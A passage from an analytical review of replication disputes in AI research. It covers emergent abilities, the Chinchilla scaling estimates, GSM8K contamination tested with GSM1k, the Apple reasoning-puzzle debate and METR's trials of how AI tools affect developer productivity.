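Multiple-choice scores are still all-or-nothing, since a model that nearly chooses the right answer gets no credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore scored models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, by the probability they gave to the right answer. It also used the Brier score, a smooth measure of prediction error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The models stayed near chance until their training loss fell below a certain level,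 and then improved on every measure. This is good evidence against the claim that jumps exist only because of the metric.

The paper also proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with lower training loss, whatever their size. Size is a poor guide to when an ability appears. In Wei's list, the threshold for MMLU is 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, though the subjects are not exactly the same. Besiroglu's formula gives Chinchilla a slightly lower loss than Gopher (1.97 against 2.00), and Chinchilla also has the higher MMLU score.

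If this is right, jumps are real but partly predictable. Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute another model needs to reach that loss. This doesn't help with abilities that no model has yet shown.

Chance during training can also affect whether a study finds a sudden jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, the researchers also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly, and the two groups remained. If half the models of a certain size learn a skill, a study that trains one model per size may find a sudden jump at that size or miss it, while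 the average over many models rises gradually.

Other researchers explain the jumps differently or use "emergent" to mean something else. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models just get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. It also notes some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports the view that a smooth curve can still contain a meaningful jump if it rises past some baseline of competence.

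The disagreement was still unresolved in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have seen sharp changes under smooth metrics and inside models during a single training run. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in how a model works. Wei and colleagues had also described jumps between small and large models, which are different from jumps during one model's training.

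### Why only the first dispute closed

| | Size or data | Chinchilla's third estimate | Sudden abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone fix predictions in advance? | Yes, for the tests at two budgets | No, but the published estimates already conflicted | Mostly not |
| Could others get the data and code? | Not Hoffmann's data, but the replicators shared theirs | Only by recovering the data from a figure | Only in part, since companies kept most of the models private |
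| Did both sides mean the same quantity? | Yes, once they counted parameters alike | Yes | No |

None of these studies seems to have had a registered plan. But Kaplan and colleagues had published a formula for the best model size for any compute budget, so Hoffmann and colleagues could train a model of that size and compare it with their own choice. Wei and colleagues only described abilities that had already appeared, and wrote that their analysis couldn't predict the scale at which the next one would appear.

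Access to data affected how quickly people found mistakes. The error in Hoffmann's third estimate lasted two years, although anyone with the data could have found it by repeating the fit. Porian and colleagues released their data, code and trained models, and the other two replications released their code. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to replicate them.

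Kaplan and Hoffmann differed most in what they measured. Both wanted the lowest loss for a given compute budget, but they counted parameters differently, and either count can be converted into the other. A second apparent conflict also came from a difference in measurement. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.057, while estimates from Chinchilla's data ranged from 0.155 to 0.178. The Chinchilla estimates exclude the part of the loss that no model can remove. Fitting the total loss, as Kaplan did, lowers Chinchilla's exponent to about 0.05.

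No such conversion exists for "sudden". Wei and colleagues claimed that abilities appear sharply and that nobody can predict when. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in one score can come from a gradual rise in another. Both descriptions of the scores can be true, and a user who needs correct sums may reasonably care more about the exact-match score. Redefining emergence in terms of loss answered part of the criticism, but it replaced the original claim about model size with one about loss.

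The claim about prediction is easier to test. In the example with ten-token answers, someone who had seen only the first three models could extend the trend to 80% of tokens correct and predict an exact-match score of about 11% for the fourth. Someone who thinks the jumps are real could predict that the share of correct tokens will depart from its trend at a specific loss. Training several models of the fourth size would show which prediction was better without relying on a single run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as changing the prompts and removing the worked examples from them. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how large a departure from the trend counts as a jump.

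## Past replications of benchmark scores, puzzle tests and a productivity trial

People who argued about GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, agreed on the measure, whereas the argument over sudden abilities stalled partly because the two sides measured different things. OpenAI published the test's 8,500 problems in 2021, and each needs only basic arithmetic. By June 2024 the best models answered more than 95% correctly. Sceptics suspected that the training data contained the problems or close copies. If so, scores should fall on equally hard unpublished problems, but they should stay the same if the models had learned to reason about arithmetic.

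### New problems for an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of unpublished problems modelled on GSM8K. The team, at the data company Scale AI, showed people three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and asked them to write a new one of similar difficulty without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

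The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two language models with training data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because such early models solve few problems of either kind.

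| Models | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral families | Worse at almost every size (6 points worse for Phi-2) |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | Also worse, but to a lesser extent |
| Leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Little or no drop, and Claude models often did slightly better |

The largest drop for any model was about 8 points, which is far too large to be chance. With sets of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points for a model that scores 80%, and about two points for one that scores 95%, so a one-point drop in a single model is not evidence of a real difference. The drops within model families are more convincing, because chance would not lower the scores of nearly every Phi and Mistral model.

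The exception was Mistral Large, the company's largest model, which showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it was the only Mistral model trained without the test problems. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so it does well on new ones even if it has seen the old ones. Even the models with large drops had learned to solve some new problems. Phi-2 still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

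The replication showed how far the scores overstated ability, but not exactly why. To look for memorisation, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, which may have conveyed the correct reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Developers can also inflate a score without any test problems leaking into the training data, by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the test.

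The question about GSM8K matters less now, because the best models score above 95% and the test can hardly rank them. Researchers have begun to suspect leaks in harder tests too. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that reasoning models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better. They suggest that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data. A leak may explain the gap, but each year's competition has only 30 problems. For a model that solves about 70% of them, the choice of problems alone could produce a gap of 20 points between two years. GSM1k could detect a much smaller gap because it had forty times as many problems and people had matched them to the originals.

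### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles instead because they were concerned about leaked problems, and because a researcher can make a puzzle harder without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

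Shojaee and colleagues gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size, and used a program to check every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference. The researchers concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as further proof that reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

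Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never all get across. Apple's team had tested such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure, so even a model that correctly identified the puzzle as impossible scored zero.

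Lawsen also argued that long answers had exceeded the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have written one from memory.

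The output limit can't explain most of the failures. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the limit. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen estimated that models would reach the limit at about seven disks, assuming that they write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Readers objected that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. In the corrected reply, Lawsen argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may account for some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk solution typically came at around move 40.

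In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because most models had failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

### Repeating the tests without the faults

Other researchers could remove the impossible puzzles without changing the rest of the test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, although the models Apple tested had failed with that boat at three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which is the most pairs a boat that size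 can get across. The puzzle's difficulty depends on how few solutions exist, not on how many people have to cross.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so no answer came near the output limit, and Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

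Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. No answer reached the length limit, but accuracy still fell to nearly zero by eight disks. They then had versions of the models without the extra reasoning make one move at a time in a program that displayed the disks and blocked illegal moves. These versions failed with even fewer disks, mostly because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which the models fail is uncertain, but their results agree with those of the other two teams.

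The observation held up for the Tower of Hanoi, where 2025 reasoning models working without tools failed at about eight disks, but the River Crossing evidence mostly did not hold up.

### Whether a collapse needs a special explanation

A sudden fall in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning has broken down, because errors compound over many moves just as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

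$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

The table shows two hypothetical models, one with an error rate of 1% per move and the other with 0.1%.

| Disks | Moves | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The model with a 1% error rate appears to collapse at eight disks, although it is equally reliable on every move. Asking for a few moves at a time would not help, since it would still have to make 255 moves without a mistake. The better model makes a tenth as many errors but gets only about three disks further.

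Shojaee and colleagues have two replies to this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, so that randomness alone does not explain its mistakes. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. These are fair objections to the simplest version of the formula. They suggest that the error rate rises with the size of the puzzle, which is a much weaker claim than that models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

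Results from newer models support this. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a paper by two researchers affiliated with Apple, used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap places along a row. The models Apple tested in 2025 had failed at it with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé included the solution procedure in the prompt, split the puzzle into short stretches, had the model look several moves ahead, and used a vote to choose between its answers when they disagreed. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. That requires an average reliability of about 99.93% per move.

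GPT-5.2 made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces when it wrote out the new board. Voting alone can't correct a mistake that a model makes most of the time. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, errors are rarer and more evenly spread across moves, so voting works well. Pushkin and Abbé cite an earlier project by Meyerson and colleagues that used voting on each move to complete a million-step version without an error.

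These successes depend on software that divides up the work, so they don't refute Apple's claim about models that answer in one go. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) retested that claim on nine puzzles with six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly past a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50 points. They infer that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But their paper includes the formula above, under which even a perfectly steady reasoner fails abruptly. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. A better test would compare each model's results with the curve predicted from its error rate on small puzzles, and count only a clear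 shortfall as collapse.

By the end, the two sides mostly disagreed about what "reasoning" means, which more attempts at the Tower of Hanoi can't settle. Lawsen counts a correct program as evidence that a model understands the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues exclude programs, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam.

### METR's trial of AI tools

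A replication can reuse the same puzzles a year later, but programmers and their tools will have changed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, but tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI.

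The trial's design was strong because it compared each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. But the sample was small, at sixteen developers, and all of them knew their projects well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

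| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

These results are the source of the 1.04 to 1.2 times speed-up that Lifland and colleagues cited in their forecasts. People have both overstated and understated them. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that announced an 18% productivity boost even though METR had warned that the data were unreliable. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the estimate for the original developers was essentially unchanged, although it had gone from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to tasks taking 18% less time.

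That change is probably not due to chance alone, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. If both are ordinary 95% intervals from independent samples, the estimates differ by about 2.3 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The size of the speed-up is much less certain.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The second trial ran into trouble because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

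A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, so it saves 24% of the total time. Holding back two of those three tasks from the trial lowers the measured saving to 10%, and holding back all three lowers it to zero.

Random assignment can't correct this, because the developers chose their tasks before METR assigned them. After assignment, some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the ones they complete make work without AI look faster than it is. Some also did other work while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

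METR thinks its figures probably understate AI's benefit, and calls them "only very weak evidence" for how much that benefit has grown. This kind of selection makes AI look less useful, so it can't easily explain why the returning developers went from slower to faster with AI. In its progress report, METR says its data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially.

### A new trial of a different claim

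The original claim was about the tools of early 2025. Developers could have been slower with those and faster with the tools of 2026, so even a perfect second trial would not have shown whether the original result was right. By Nosek and Errington's definition, the second trial is a replication of the original only if a speed-up would make people less confident that the slowdown was real, and for most people it would not. Some readers took the original to show that AI slows experienced programmers down in general. The second trial does test that broader claim, which now looks wrong.

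Between the trials, the tools improved, developers gained practice with them, and METR lowered the pay and recruited people from smaller and newer projects. A replicator could separate the effect of better tools from that of practice by randomly assigning each task to no AI, the tools of early 2025 or current tools. If the old tools still slowed people down, the original result would have been replicated with the same tools, and better tools would explain the change. If the old tools now saved time, practice would be the likelier explanation, or the original result may have been a fluke. This design would work only while companies still offer the old models, and developers might dislike using old tools almost as much as having no AI.

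METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with better pay would lose fewer developers but would cover less of their normal work. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but nobody would be working on their own projects. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would solve the problem of missing tasks, but even more developers would refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

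Researchers can also estimate productivity gains without a trial. In February 2026, METR published a study in which Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR staff's sessions with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Surveys are easier still, but the original trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered that finding.

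Time per task may also be the wrong measure. *Vibe Coding* describes records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A company's programmers could therefore finish tasks sooner without its products improving any faster. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research needs to know how fast the products improve.

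### What made a clear answer possible

The GSM8K dispute was easy to test by replication because both sides accepted the score as the measure, the new problems changed only one thing, and anyone could rerun the downloadable models. The objection from Apple's critics that some puzzles were impossible was nearly as easy to test, because researchers could remove those puzzles and rerun the rest within weeks. Su and colleagues could still use Claude 3.7 Sonnet that autumn, so they tested the same claim on one of the same models, which left only a disagreement about a word.

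In METR's trial, people agreed on the measure and knew what had gone wrong, but nobody could fix it without changing the study. Better pay, set tasks and shorter trials would each bring in different people or different work. AI also improved faster than the trial could be run and reported. At the rate Cotra estimates for 2025, AI's time horizon roughly tripled between the start of the second trial and the announcement of its results.

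Anyone who replicates METR's time-horizon trend will face both situations. Giving existing models new tasks of the same kind is much like writing GSM1k. Timing people on long tasks is more like the productivity trial, because engineers who dislike working without AI for two hours are very unlikely to agree to do it for two months. But human times, unlike models, remain usable after a company withdraws a product. A team that times people on long private tasks now can use the results for every later model, as long as the tasks stay secret.
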